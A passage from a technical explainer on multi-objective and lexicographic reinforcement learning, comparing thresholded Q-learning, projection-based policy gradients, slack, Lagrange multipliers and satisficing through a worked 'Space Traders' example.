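If each branch has to reach 0.6 separately, the agent must choose the careful plan on both, which gives an average cost of 35 and a success probability of 0.8. Choosing the cheap plan on the rare branch lowers the average cost to 27 and the overall success probability to 0.7, which is still above 0.6. A threshold applied within the rare branch rules out this option because the surplus from the common branch doesn't count toward it.

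### Attempted repairs

In their 2024 study of Space Traders, Ding and colleagues tested the standard algorithm and three modifications. They trained each version 20 times, for 20,000 trips per run, and counted how many runs ended at DI. They repeated the tests with a learning rate that fell to zero, so that lucky or unlucky trips late in training could no longer move the estimates.

| Version | Ended at DI, constant learning rate | Ended at DI, falling learning rate |
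|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for a lost ship | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics about other runs | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One value for each complete policy | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the falling learning rate, the standard algorithm ended at ID all 20 times, so its single success with the constant rate was due to noise.

The first repair changes the reward for a lost ship from 0 to −1, which moves the equivalent threshold from 0.88 to 0.76. The agent adds the average reward of its earlier choices to its Q-values. If the ship took the direct route to B, that average is −0.1. The direct route back adds 0.8, and the total of 0.7 is below the threshold, so the agent takes the indirect route instead.

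This depends on the layout of the problem. When Ding and colleagues delayed the penalty by adding an intermediate state to the direct route out, the accumulated reward at B was zero again, and none of the 20 runs ended at DI.

The second repair estimates how often the agent visits each state and what it earns on average in the runs that miss that state. It then evaluates each action by the average over all runs, which addresses the cause directly. Ding and colleagues tested it by swapping the times of the two legs, which makes ID the best policy, with an expected time of 15.5 against 18.7 for DI. The agent still chose DI in 15 runs with the constant rate and in all 20 with the falling rate.

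They traced this to the agent's exploratory moves, which lowered its estimate of how often it reaches B, so the direct route back appeared to miss the floor even after a safe outward leg. The repair had produced the right answer in the original problem even though it could not distinguish the two cases.

The third repair treats each of the nine policies as a single choice the agent makes before departure. This removes the local decisions, and the failures that remain with a constant learning rate come from noise alone. In one run, a series of lucky trips raised the estimate for DD above 0.88, and the agent temporarily ranked it first. With an ordinary reward, a small error leads at worst to a slightly inferior choice, but near a threshold it can completely change the ranking. The method is useless for larger problems because they have far too many policies.

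### Failures without randomness

Thresholded Q-learning can also fail in deterministic environments. Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives to describe when this happens. An endpoint objective gives rewards only in the final states of a run, while a path objective gives some along the way. A terminating objective pushes the agent to end the run, as a time penalty does.

| Objective with a threshold | Last objective | Thresholded Q-learning |
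|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Worked in an earlier experiment |
| Endpoint, non-terminating | Any | Worked for urban driving |
| Path | Any | Failed in an earlier experiment |
| Endpoint, terminating | Non-terminating | Fails in a simple maze |

They added the last row, which covers a common kind of task, in which the agent must reach a goal and should behave well on the way. Each of the two successes is a single case study, so they don't show that the method works throughout those classes.

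In the maze, the goal is two squares above the start, with a penalty square in between. The direct path takes two moves and a detour takes four. The first objective gives a reward of 1 at the goal, and the second is to avoid penalties.

With clipped Q-values and discounting, only the move into the goal can have a value that reaches the threshold, whatever the threshold is. The agent therefore chooses every earlier move by the first objective alone and goes straight through the penalty square.

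Unclipped values lead to a different failure. With γ = 0.9, the first step of the direct path is worth 0.9 and the first step of the detour 0.729. On the square beside the goal, moving into the goal is worth 1, and bumping into the outer wall is worth 0.9 because the agent can still reach the goal on the next step. A threshold of 0.729 or less allows the detour, but it also allows the agent to bump into the wall forever without penalty. Any higher threshold excludes the detour.

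A slack has the same problem, because it would have to be at least 0.171 to allow the detour and below 0.1 to exclude the wall. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that both conditions can hold only if γ is below about 0.62, but γ is usually near 1. Without discounting, every move is worth 1 and the agent never has to reach the goal.

They also tried to repair the algorithm. One version updates each Q-value using the action the agent would actually take next, so the value of bumping into the wall falls below the threshold once the agent would repeat it. The agent then goes back to entering the goal, and the value of bumping rises again. The estimates can cycle like this forever.

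### Changing the whole policy at once

Policy gradient methods use expected returns from the start of a run instead of testing thresholds state by state. They describe a policy by adjustable numbers, its parameters, and estimate how each expected return changes with them. The rates of change for each return form its gradient, which points in the direction that increases the return fastest.

The Lexicographic Projection Algorithm by Tercan and Prabhu finds the first objective that is still below its threshold and takes its gradient. If every objective has reached its threshold, it takes the gradient of the last one. It then removes the part of this direction that would reduce any higher-priority objective and moves the parameters a small step along what remains. If no acceptable direction remains, it stops.

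Space Traders shows the effect of one such projection. Suppose the ship always returns by the indirect route, and the parameters are i and d, the probabilities of flying indirect and direct from A. The rest of the time it teleports. Then

success = 0.85 + 0.15i + 0.05d
expected time = 8.5 + 13.5i + 6d

At DI, i is 0 and d is 1. Time falls fastest in the direction (−13.5, −6), which also lowers success. Adding 93 times the gradient of success, (0.15, 0.05), cancels the drop in success and gives (0.45, −1.35). For every three percentage points the agent takes from the direct route, one therefore goes to the indirect route and two to the teleport.

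Following this direction until d reaches zero gives a policy that flies indirect a third of the time and teleports otherwise. Success is still 0.9, but the expected time has fallen from 14.5 to 13. An optional rule lets the algorithm use up any surplus above a threshold. Here, using the surplus of 0.02 reduces the time to 11.2, the constrained optimum.

This calculation is exact because both formulas are linear. Returns are usually curved functions of the parameters, so a step at a right angle to an objective's gradient can lower that objective slightly. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require a smaller angle, 90° − Δ, between the step and each higher-priority gradient. A larger Δ protects the higher-priority objectives better but leaves fewer directions to choose from.

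They prove that with small enough steps, no step lowers a higher-priority objective, and every step improves the current one until it reaches its optimum or no acceptable direction remains. The proof assumes that every objective is a smooth, concave function of the parameters. Expected returns generally aren't concave, so for most reinforcement learning problems the result motivates the method but doesn't guarantee this behavior.

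Even under these assumptions, the algorithm can stop before it reaches the best solution. One test used the functions F₁ = −4x² − y² + xy and F₂ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 0.5)², with a threshold of −0.5 on F₁. The algorithm raised F₂ to −0.580, or to −0.554 with the rule for using up surpluses. The best value of F₂ that meets the threshold is about −0.438.

The other evidence comes from small experiments. In a maze where the first objective was to avoid penalties and the second was to save time, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. When the first objective was to reach the goal and the second was to avoid penalties, 4 of 10 runs did. The results are modest, but thresholded Q-learning fails in both settings.

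A third test used a tree of left and right turns with 32 fruits at the ends, each with six nutritional values. With a suitable Δ, the algorithm found the fruit that matched the user's thresholds. Thresholded Q-learning and the projection with Δ = 0 both failed to find it. Performance was sensitive to Δ, which the designer has to tune.

### Projection without thresholds

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that setting thresholds requires knowing the reward scale in advance and tuning repeatedly. Their method uses no thresholds by default. To a first approximation, no step may lower a higher-priority objective, however well that objective is already doing. This is a strict ordering, so a designer who wants a floor has to build it into the reward.

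The method looks for the permitted direction closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority objective. Removing conflicts with one gradient can create new conflicts with another, so it uses Dykstra's algorithm, which goes through the gradients repeatedly and keeps track of its earlier corrections. With three objectives, the algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver, but this advantage had disappeared by about 100 objectives.

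The closest permitted direction often leaves the higher-priority objectives unchanged, so they never improve. To avoid this, the method draws a random number N before each update and works only on the top N objectives. Qiu and colleagues call this subproblem exploration.

Qiu and colleagues present a proof that the method converges to a local or global lexicographic optimum, given smooth objectives and suitable learning rates. The proof requires a step size of at most 2gᵢ·d / (Lᵢ‖d‖²) for every objective i, where gᵢ is its gradient, d is the chosen direction and Lᵢ measures curvature. When objectives conflict, the closest permitted direction is at a right angle to at least one higher-priority gradient, which makes gᵢ·d zero, so the step size must also be zero. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the change in each objective per update, but the bound can be negative.

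In the main experiment, an agent had to stay inside a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Method | Stay inside | Avoid obstacle | Reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Lexicographic method with multipliers | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without subproblem exploration | 100 | −12 | 704 |
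| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle, and it gave up much of the goal reward to do so, as the priorities require. The score of 98 on the first objective is slightly below the others, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to leftover exploration noise.

A test on a simulated humanoid robot gives less support to the claim of strict priority. The objectives, in order of priority, were staying upright, moving forward and saving energy. Compared with a standard algorithm trained on a weighted sum, LPPG-RL raised the forward reward from 62 to 108 and reduced the energy cost from 27 to 16. But its reward for staying upright was 543, compared with 571 for the weighted sum. The difference is within the variation between training runs, but under strict priority the weighted sum would rank first on these averages. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower reward to subproblem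 exploration, which devotes only part of the training to the top objective.

### Priorities among teachers

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) uses a similar projection to train a language model from several specialist models, each good at one objective. The student model writes an answer to a mathematical problem, and the method checks the objectives in order, from correctness down to conciseness. The specialist for the first objective on which the answer falls short supplies a correction. The method removes the parts of this correction that oppose the specialists for higher-priority objectives.

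The test for correctness is absolute, but an answer falls short on a graded quality such as conciseness if it scores below the average of the student's answers to the same problem. That average changes as the student's answers change, so it isn't a floor in the usual sense.

With four specialists, the student kept about 90% of their gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method. With two specialists, it kept all of the gains in accuracy and reasoning quality but only 46.9% of the gain in conciseness. Jang and colleagues call the method a local heuristic and claim no guarantee for the policy as a whole. The method goes through the higher-priority specialists only once, so some conflicts can remain even within a single correction.

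## Strict priority, slack, and floors that cannot all be met

Suppose the designer of Space Traders raises the success floor from 0.88 to 0.95 and keeps the limit of 15 on expected time. No policy meets both, because even a randomised policy can reach a success probability of at most 0.922 within that limit.

The table shows how each formulation responds if the agent may randomise.

| Formulation | Success | Expected time | Floor missed |
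|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained problem | – | – | No solution |
| Thresholded ordering, success first | 0.95 | 17.5 | Time |
| Thresholded ordering, time first | 0.922 | 15 | Success |
| Weighted sum, w = 80 | 0.85 | 8.5 | Success |
| Weighted sum, w = 100 | 1.00 | 22 | Time |

A TLO meets the floor with the higher priority and then gets as close as it can to the other. When success has priority, the agent takes the indirect route out with probability 2/3 and teleports out otherwise, and it always returns by the indirect route. An agent limited to deterministic policies would choose II when success has priority and DI when time does.

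The weighted sum doesn't show that the floors conflict. Its score doesn't include them, so at w = 100 the agent flies II whether the success floor is 0.88 or 0.95. A designer who checks the result will notice that II breaks the time limit, but can't tell from this whether the floors conflict or the weight is wrong, because II breaks the limit in both cases.

Solving the constrained problem as a linear program shows that the constraints conflict, but not how to resolve the conflict. Qiu and colleagues argue for prioritizing constraints because most safe reinforcement learning methods treat them as an unordered set, and so have no solution when the constraints conflict.

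### Multipliers that never stop growing

An agent that learns with Lagrange multipliers doesn't get a report of infeasibility. Let λ₁ be the multiplier on the success floor and λ₂ the one on the time limit, with step sizes η₁ and η₂. Since 90 × success − time is at most 68, every policy satisfies

90 × (0.95 − success) + (time − 15) ≥ 2.5

The quantity 90λ₁/η₁ + λ₂/η₂ therefore rises by at least 2.5 in every round, so the multipliers grow without bound. Paternain and colleagues state more generally that an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier.

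The agent's behaviour depends on the ratio λ₁ / (1 + λ₂), which acts as the weight on success. In the long run this ratio stays close to 90, and the agent switches between TI and II. How often it flies each one depends on the step sizes. If they are equal, the averages approach a success probability of 0.922 and a time just above 15, because a violation measured in time units is a much larger number than one measured in probability. If η₁ is 8,100 times η₂, the averages approach 0.936 and 16.25, which misses both floors. A programmer who picks step sizes to keep training stable therefore also decides how the shortfall is split between the two floors.

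A growing multiplier doesn't prove that the floors conflict, because it can also grow while an agent is still learning to meet floors that are compatible. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) points out that an agent usually violates its constraint at the start of training, before it has learned the task. The multiplier can become very large in the meantime, and many learning algorithms become unstable when their values are large or swing widely.

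Some methods drop constraints to get out of the deadlock. Tercan and Prabhu describe a gradient method by Uchibe and Doya that ignores the most violated constraints until it finds an acceptable direction. They object that a designer who ranks the constraints by importance can't accept this, because an ignored constraint may be the most important one. Which constraints are most violated also depends on the units, as the step sizes did.

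### Adding one floor at a time

Tercan and Prabhu show how to solve a thresholded ordering as a series of constrained problems. The order matters only when the floors conflict, so the main task is to find how many floors, counting from the top, a single policy can meet. The simplest way is to test the first floor alone, then the first two together, and so on until no feasible policy exists. A binary search is faster, needing at most four tests for ten floors. It works because if the first five floors conflict, so do the first six.

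When the floors cannot all be met under this ordering, the agent maximises the first objective whose floor it can't reach, subject to the floors above it, because clipping leaves returns below a threshold unchanged. Lower-priority objectives only break exact ties.

In Space Traders, the agent can meet the 0.95 success floor but not both floors at once. With success ranked first, it therefore minimises time subject to the success floor, which gives a time of 17.5. Adding fuel as a third objective would have no influence, because only one mixture of routes achieves both 0.95 success and a time of 17.5.

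A top threshold that no policy can reach has a more drastic effect, because it makes the ordering strictly lexicographic even though the designer didn't ask for that. Suppose pirates discover the indirect route out, and 6% of the ships that take it are now lost just before they arrive at B. The highest possible success probability falls to 0.94. A threshold of 0.95 no longer clips any policy's success probability, so the ordering compares the exact probabilities and uses time only to break ties.

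The agent now flies II, with a success probability of 0.94 and an expected time of 21.4. DI would save 6.9 units of time but lower the success probability by 0.04. Before the pirates came, the agent used the same ordering and accepted a success probability 0.05 below the maximum to save 4.5 units. The designer won't learn of the change unless they compare the result with the threshold.

### Slack

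Slack avoids this by measuring the permitted loss from the best achievable value instead of fixing a level in advance. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) introduced slack for these problems because a strict order can be too rigid, rejecting even a large cost reduction that comes with a minimal risk. In Tercan and Prabhu's example, a traveller with a threshold wants to arrive within 30 minutes, while one with slack accepts a journey up to 20% longer than the fastest possible one.

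In the original Space Traders, a slack of 0.05 on success has the same effect as a threshold of 0.95, since the best achievable value is 1. After the pirates discover the indirect route, the best value is 0.94, so the slack allows 0.89. The agent then mostly flies DI, sometimes TI, and takes 13.3 units on average. Whether that is sensible depends on why the designer wanted 0.95. Slack limits how far success can fall below the best achievable value, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level. If the best achievable success were 0.6, a slack of 0.05 would allow 0.55.

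Wray and colleagues applied their model to a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. The order of the objectives depends on the state. If the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, with ten seconds of slack so that the car can favour roads where it can drive itself. If the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving comes first. On a map of Boston, the policy took the more direct route with an attentive driver and a longer, self-driving route with a tired one. They also constructed a four-state problem in which no weighted sum of the objectives can produce such a policy, because two of the states would need a weight of 1/3 on the first objective and the other two would need 2/3.

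### Slack applied state by state

Like Li and Czarnecki's later method, the algorithm that Wray and colleagues used filters the actions in each state instead of comparing complete policies. It allows a local slack η at each decision, so the total loss can grow to η / (1 − γ). To keep this loss within the designer's slack δ, Wray and colleagues set η = (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.99, the slack for each decision is only 1% of δ.

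This rule protects against an agent that uses its full allowance at every step, but most agents would do better to use it all on one or two important decisions. Suppose the total slack on success in Space Traders is 0.12. With two decisions and no discounting, each gets 0.06. That is too little for the direct route, so the agent can't use any of its slack and flies II. The total would have allowed DI, which saves 7.5 units, or a mixture that saves 10.8. The agent would still choose the indirect route out if it took 1,000 units, so there is no limit to how much worse the result can be.

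Giving each decision the full 0.12 doesn't help, because it leads to DD, which loses too many ships. Tercan and Prabhu note that the slacks that come with a guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. They also report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) think the algorithm can still be useful in practice if one ignores the bound and gives up the guarantee.

### Slack as a series of constrained problems

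Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein found an exact method, which Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, describe and extend:

1. Maximise the first objective without constraints.
2. Subtract its slack from the best value and make the result a floor.
3. Maximise the second objective subject to that floor.
4. Turn its best value into a floor in the same way, and continue down the order.

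In Space Traders, the best value for success in the first problem is 1. A slack of 0.12 then sets a floor of 0.88 on success in the second problem, where the minimum time is 11.2, as before.

If the first of these problems has a solution, the rest are all feasible, because the best policy from each step meets the floor that step creates. Miura and colleagues prove a version of this for tasks in which the agent must reach a goal. If some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state, and every policy that might never reach it has an infinite cost on the first objective, then some optimal policy is certain to reach it. They present this as an advantage over constrained problems when a designer has no clear budget in mind.

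As in other constrained problems, the optimal policy may have to randomise. More slack on the first objective may leave less room to improve the third, because it may allow a better value on the second, which raises that objective's floor.

In a simulated search-and-rescue task, Miura and colleagues compared the exact method with the state-by-state algorithm. As they increased the slack, the state-by-state algorithm's results jumped, while the exact method's results changed in finer steps.

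They also replaced the full linear program with a search that examines only promising states. On the larger rescue problems, the full program solved none of the 30 random instances in any setting within the limits of one hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. The search solved between 17 and 28, and generated on average only a few thousand states in problems that can have more than 88 million. But on some racetrack problems the basic search was slower than the full program, because it had to solve a new linear program each time it expanded its set of states.

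Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used a lexicographic ordering with slack to limit side effects that an agent's model of the world leaves out. The agent learns a penalty for these effects from feedback while it operates. The method reduced the side effects in tests on three problems.

### Learning with strict priorities

A learning agent doesn't know the best achievable value in advance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents two families of algorithms for this case. Both aim for a strict ordering of the objectives but allow a small tolerance τ because learned values are never exact.

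The value-based algorithms filter actions in each state, using τ as the local slack. Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action, and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of two actions.

In Space Traders, any τ below 0.05 is small enough, and the agent learns II. The condition on τ presumably covers only actions with different values, because read literally it would exclude problems with exact ties, and a strict ordering uses a lower objective only when there are exact ties. Skalse and colleagues call the condition quite strong, since a designer usually can't know the smallest difference in value beforehand. They prove that for any τ, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ / (1 − γ).

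The policy-based algorithms use Lagrange multipliers to maximise each objective while keeping every higher-priority one within a shrinking tolerance of the best value found so far. In effect, this is the series of constrained problems with the slack going to zero. To save time, the agent works on all the objectives at once but adjusts to the lower-priority ones more slowly. Every update is then a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, with weights that change during training.

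Skalse and colleagues compared their lexicographic algorithms with three constrained learners, running each method ten times in three simulated environments. The lexicographic agents minimised a safety cost first and maximised reward second. The constrained learners had limits on the average cost, on both cost and reward, or on the probability of a high cost.

- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** All the methods learned fairly safe behaviour except the one that limited the probability of a high cost. Among the safe methods, the value-based lexicographic agent earned the most reward. The policy-based ones reduced the cost more aggressively and earned less.
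- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** The value-based lexicographic agent was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-based ones earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained learners.
- **Driving through a busy intersection.** Every method had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random. One lexicographic agent and one constrained learner still earned the most reward among the safety-minded methods.

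The results mostly favour the lexicographic methods, but the methods had different goals, so a higher reward doesn't always mean better learning. Skalse and colleagues describe the intersection result as failing gracefully, because the agents improved their second objective when the first was too difficult. That description is generous. The car reached its destination more often than a random driver but collided just as often, so an operator with a fixed limit on collisions would have known not to use it.

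Their best argument for priorities is that a designer may want an agent to be as safe as possible without knowing how safe it can be. A constrained learner needs a numerical safety threshold, and a bad guess makes the problem infeasible or the constraint too lax. However, the lexicographic algorithms guarantee safety only in the policy they converge to, not during training. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies a similar hierarchy of safety and reward to offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data.

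### Two axioms about preference

A more theoretical argument for strict priority starts from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) considered preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a record of what the agent observes and does. They showed that a single reward represents such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

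Two of the axioms require that someone can compare any two lotteries and that their preferences don't run in circles. Another concerns how preferences carry over when the same step comes before two different histories. The other two matter most for floors:

- **Independence:** if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana shouldn't change their mind because a coin toss might give them chocolate instead.
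- **Continuity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues show that a constraint can violate both. Space Traders with the original floor of 0.88 gives an example of each violation if we rank every policy that meets the floor above every policy that misses it, and rank the policies that meet it by time.

Comparing II with TI shows that independence fails. II is better because TI misses the floor. If each is replaced with a fair coin toss between that policy and II, the first toss always gives II, with a time of 22. The second has a success probability of 0.925 and a time of 15.25, so it meets the floor and is faster. The preference reverses even though both policies were mixed with II.

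For continuity, let A be the constrained optimum, with a success probability of exactly 0.88 and a time of 11.2. Let B be DI and C be TI. A is better than B, and B is better than C. But any chance of C, however small, takes the gamble below the floor and makes it worse than B, while A on its own is better than B. No odds make the two equal. (The continuity example that Bowling and colleagues print contains a slip, since the history they treat as infeasible meets their constraint. Replacing it with one that violates the constraint repairs the argument.)

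A strict ordering violates only continuity. Suppose a version of II is just as safe but takes 30 units. It is worse than II and better than TT, but any gamble between II and TT is less safe than the slow version and therefore ranks below it. Independence still holds because mixing two policies with the same third policy shrinks the differences between them on every objective by the same factor. The first objective on which they differ does not change, and neither does their ranking.

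### What remains without continuity

Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying all the usual axioms except continuity can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of one, and comparing the expected lists in lexicographic order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this theorem to decisions over many steps. It assumes that past events don't change preferences about the future, unless an event makes the future irrelevant.

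Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is a single kind of catastrophe and any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative. The first number is the probability of avoiding the catastrophe, up to a constant. The second ranks equally safe policies by their expected reward when nothing goes wrong. If losing a ship is the catastrophe, DI and ID both avoid it with probability 0.9, so they are compared by the times of the ships that return, 16 and 20 units.

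Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that with finitely many states and actions, and with every objective discounted, some deterministic policy is lexicographically optimal from every starting state. In constrained problems, the optimal policy may have to randomise and can depend on the starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to independence, which strict orderings satisfy and constraints violate.

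Their theorem doesn't directly cover their model of a catastrophe, because the probability of safety is not discounted, but backward induction gives the same result for a task with a fixed number of steps. In Space Traders, the safest choice is the indirect route at both planets, wherever the agent starts.

### Whether a tiny gain in safety should outweigh everything else

Because a strict ordering lacks continuity, it can require choices that many people would reject. Suppose the indirect route out takes 12 units of time and loses one ship in 1,000, while a convoy takes 1,000 units and loses one in 2,000. Under a strict ordering that puts success first, the company must use the convoy. This saves one ship in every 2,000 trips but adds almost 2 million units of time over those trips.

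Measurement error makes this worse. DI and ID have the same probability of success, so a strict ordering should choose DI, which is 5.4 units faster. But if the agent estimates each probability from 1,000 trips, the estimates will typically differ by about 0.01, and the agent will choose the slower policy about half the time. With noisy estimates, exact ties almost never occur, so the lower objectives hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that can't be traded against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They add that a simpler single reward may be enough if the environment is known and fixed. In the original Space Traders, any weight above 90 on success selects II.

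The obvious reply to the objection is to add a threshold or slack. A success threshold of 0.95 or a slack of 0.05 removes any reason to use the convoy. Even a slack of 0.02 would treat most differences caused by measurement error as ties.

The reply works only if the designer chooses the number well. A threshold of 0.9999 is out of reach, so the agent returns to strict priority and takes the convoy. A slack of 0.0001 is hardly better, since the agent still needs the convoy on 80% of its trips. Below the threshold, or outside the slack, the smallest gain in safety still outweighs any amount of time. A designer can detect a bad choice by solving the constrained problem and checking its Lagrange multiplier, which is the extra time needed per additional percentage point of success. The multiplier is about 0.9 units of time around a floor of 0.95, but nearly 20,000 in the range that requires the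 convoy.

Thresholds and slack also violate independence. The coin toss that reversed the preference between II and TI also reverses it under a thresholded ordering with a threshold of 0.88, and under a slack of 0.12. Without independence, a deterministic policy that is optimal from every start is no longer guaranteed. In the original Space Traders, strict priority gives II, which is deterministic and optimal from either planet but takes 22 units of time. A threshold of 0.95 reduces the time to 17.5, but only if the company chooses some of its crews' routes at random.

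## Satisficing: meeting every floor without maximising

Constrained problems and thresholded orderings set floors on some objectives and then maximise the others. Satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", omits the maximisation. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who wanted a model of rational choice that fits the information and computing power people and animals actually have. Simon's decision maker sets an aspiration level, meaning a level that counts as good enough, and accepts an option that reaches it.

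For a Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set C of acceptable lists of expected returns, and the task is to

find any policy π with (V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π)) in C.

With floors, C contains every list in which Vᵢ is at least θᵢ for every i. C can also take other convex shapes. For example, a shopper may want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

In Space Traders, C requires a success probability of at least 0.88 and an expected time of at most 15. If the agent mixes TI and II, with x as the share of II, the success probability is 0.85 + 0.15x, which reaches the floor when x is at least 0.20. The expected time is 8.5 + 13.5x, which stays within the limit when x is at most 0.48. Every mixture in that range is acceptable, and so is DI. On a chart of success and time, the achievable returns that meet both requirements fill a triangle. Its corners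 are the fastest acceptable result (0.88 and 11.2), the safest (0.922 and 15) and the one that only just meets both requirements (0.88 and 15).

### Achievability queries

If the model is known, the linear program for the constrained problem also solves the satisficing problem. The designer turns every objective into a constraint and accepts any feasible solution.

Researchers in probabilistic model checking, which verifies systems that behave partly at random, call this an achievability query. Their requirements often concern whole histories, such as "every request from client 1 eventually gets a response". *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an algorithm that decides whether some policy satisfies several such requirements with given probabilities, and produces one if it exists. For a fixed list of requirements,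 the running time is polynomial in the size of the model. The policy may need to randomise and may need memory. For example, a robot that has to visit two places must remember which one it has already visited.

Etessami and colleagues also showed why it helps to ask only for an acceptable policy. They constructed models with n states and two objectives in which the number of corners on the Pareto front grows faster than any polynomial in n. Listing the whole front therefore takes too long, but it is still feasible to check whether some policy meets a given pair of floors.

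*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) replaced the linear program with a series of weighted sums, each of which a standard method can solve. This made the analysis up to 150 times faster and allowed models more than ten times as large. Tools such as PRISM, Storm and MultiGain use the same kind of iterative calculation, according to *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024).

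In Space Traders, weighted sums can be used to test whether both floors are achievable. Suppose the first weight on success is 100. The best policy is II, which scores 78. A policy exactly on both floors, with success of 0.88 and an expected time of 15, would score 100 × 0.88 − 15 = 73. This is below the best score, so this weight doesn't rule the floors out. But II breaks the time limit, so the search continues with a weight at which the point on the floors scores higher than II. At a weight of 50, that point scores 29 and II scores 28. The best policy at this weight is TT, which scores 36.1, so the floors may still be achievable. A mixture of 60% II and 40% TT meets both floors, with success of 0.889 and an expected time of 13.2, so the search stops.

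The same method can prove that floors conflict. If a point that exactly meets every floor scores higher than every policy at some weight, no policy meets all the floors. For example, a weight of 90 shows that no policy can meet a success floor of 0.95 with the same time limit.

These answers usually involve randomisation. For deterministic policies, Röpke and colleagues address a similar question with the search they run at each step of their method. This search does more than satisfice because, when it succeeds, it must return a policy that no other policy beats on every objective at once.

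### Steering the average

Another method, approachability, keeps a running average of the returns and corrects it whenever it leaves the acceptable set. It comes from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about repeated games. *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2004) extended it to agents that learn in an unknown environment and connected the acceptable set to Simon's aspiration levels.

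For example, a thermostat might have to keep the long-run average temperature within a range. The heater always overshoots the range and the cooler always undershoots it, by amounts that depend on the weather. The thermostat turns on the cooler when the average so far is too high and the heater when it is too low. When the average is within the range, it can use either.

With several objectives, the controller finds the point of the acceptable set closest to the current average, uses the direction towards that point as weights, and follows a policy that does well on the resulting weighted sum. Suppose a company in Space Traders starts with II, and for simplicity each trip yields exactly its expected result. Its average success is 1.00 and its average time is 22. The closest acceptable point differs only in time, so the company flies TT. The averages fall to 0.861 and 11, which is fast enough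 but not safe enough, so it flies II again. After three trips the averages are 0.9075 and 14.7, which meet both requirements, and the company can choose any policy for the next trip.

Steering works if Blackwell's condition holds. Each average outside the set has a corresponding line through the closest acceptable point, at a right angle to the direction of steering. For every such average, the agent needs a policy whose expected return lies on or beyond that line, whatever the environment does. For a convex set, the condition is also necessary, because if it fails, an opponent who controls the disturbances can keep the average away from the set forever.

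Steering is mainly useful when there may be an opponent. Mannor and Shimkin note that without one, a fixed policy that may randomise can reach any set that steering can. They simulated a greenhouse in which an adversary controlled the weather and no fixed policy could guarantee acceptable temperature and humidity. Their learner used nine steering directions, and over 100,000 steps the average temperature and humidity moved to the acceptable set and stayed mostly on its edge. More objectives can require many more directions. With three objectives, halving the permitted error multiplies their bound on the number of directions by eight.

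Their method updates the direction each time the system returns to a particular state. That fails when the state is a continuous quantity such as temperature, because the system almost never returns to exactly the same value. Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2025), in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, instead update it when the system returns to a region of states after a minimum number of steps. They prove that the average ends up no further from the acceptable set than the amount by which the learned policies miss Blackwell's condition. That amount includes the learning algorithm's errors, so the result doesn't guarantee that the average reaches the set.

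### A learner that only has to be good enough

In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues used approachability to train a policy before deployment. In each round, their algorithm sets weights that emphasise the current shortfalls, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy for those weights. The final policy follows one of these policies, drawn at random before each run. After T rounds, its distance from the acceptable set exceeds the smallest possible distance by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T, plus a term for errors in learning and measurement.

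To find an acceptable policy, the learner needs only a response whose weighted surplus over the floors is zero or more, not one that maximises the weighted sum. If the floors are compatible, such a response exists for every choice of weights. If the learner can't find one, the algorithm reports that the floors conflict, though in practice the learner may have missed a response that exists.

This lets the learner find DI. DI exceeds both floors, so its weighted surplus is positive for any weights. Miryoosefi and colleagues store earlier responses and reuse any that still pass the test, so once the learner finds DI, it can return DI in every later round. A learner required to maximise the weighted sum would never choose DI.

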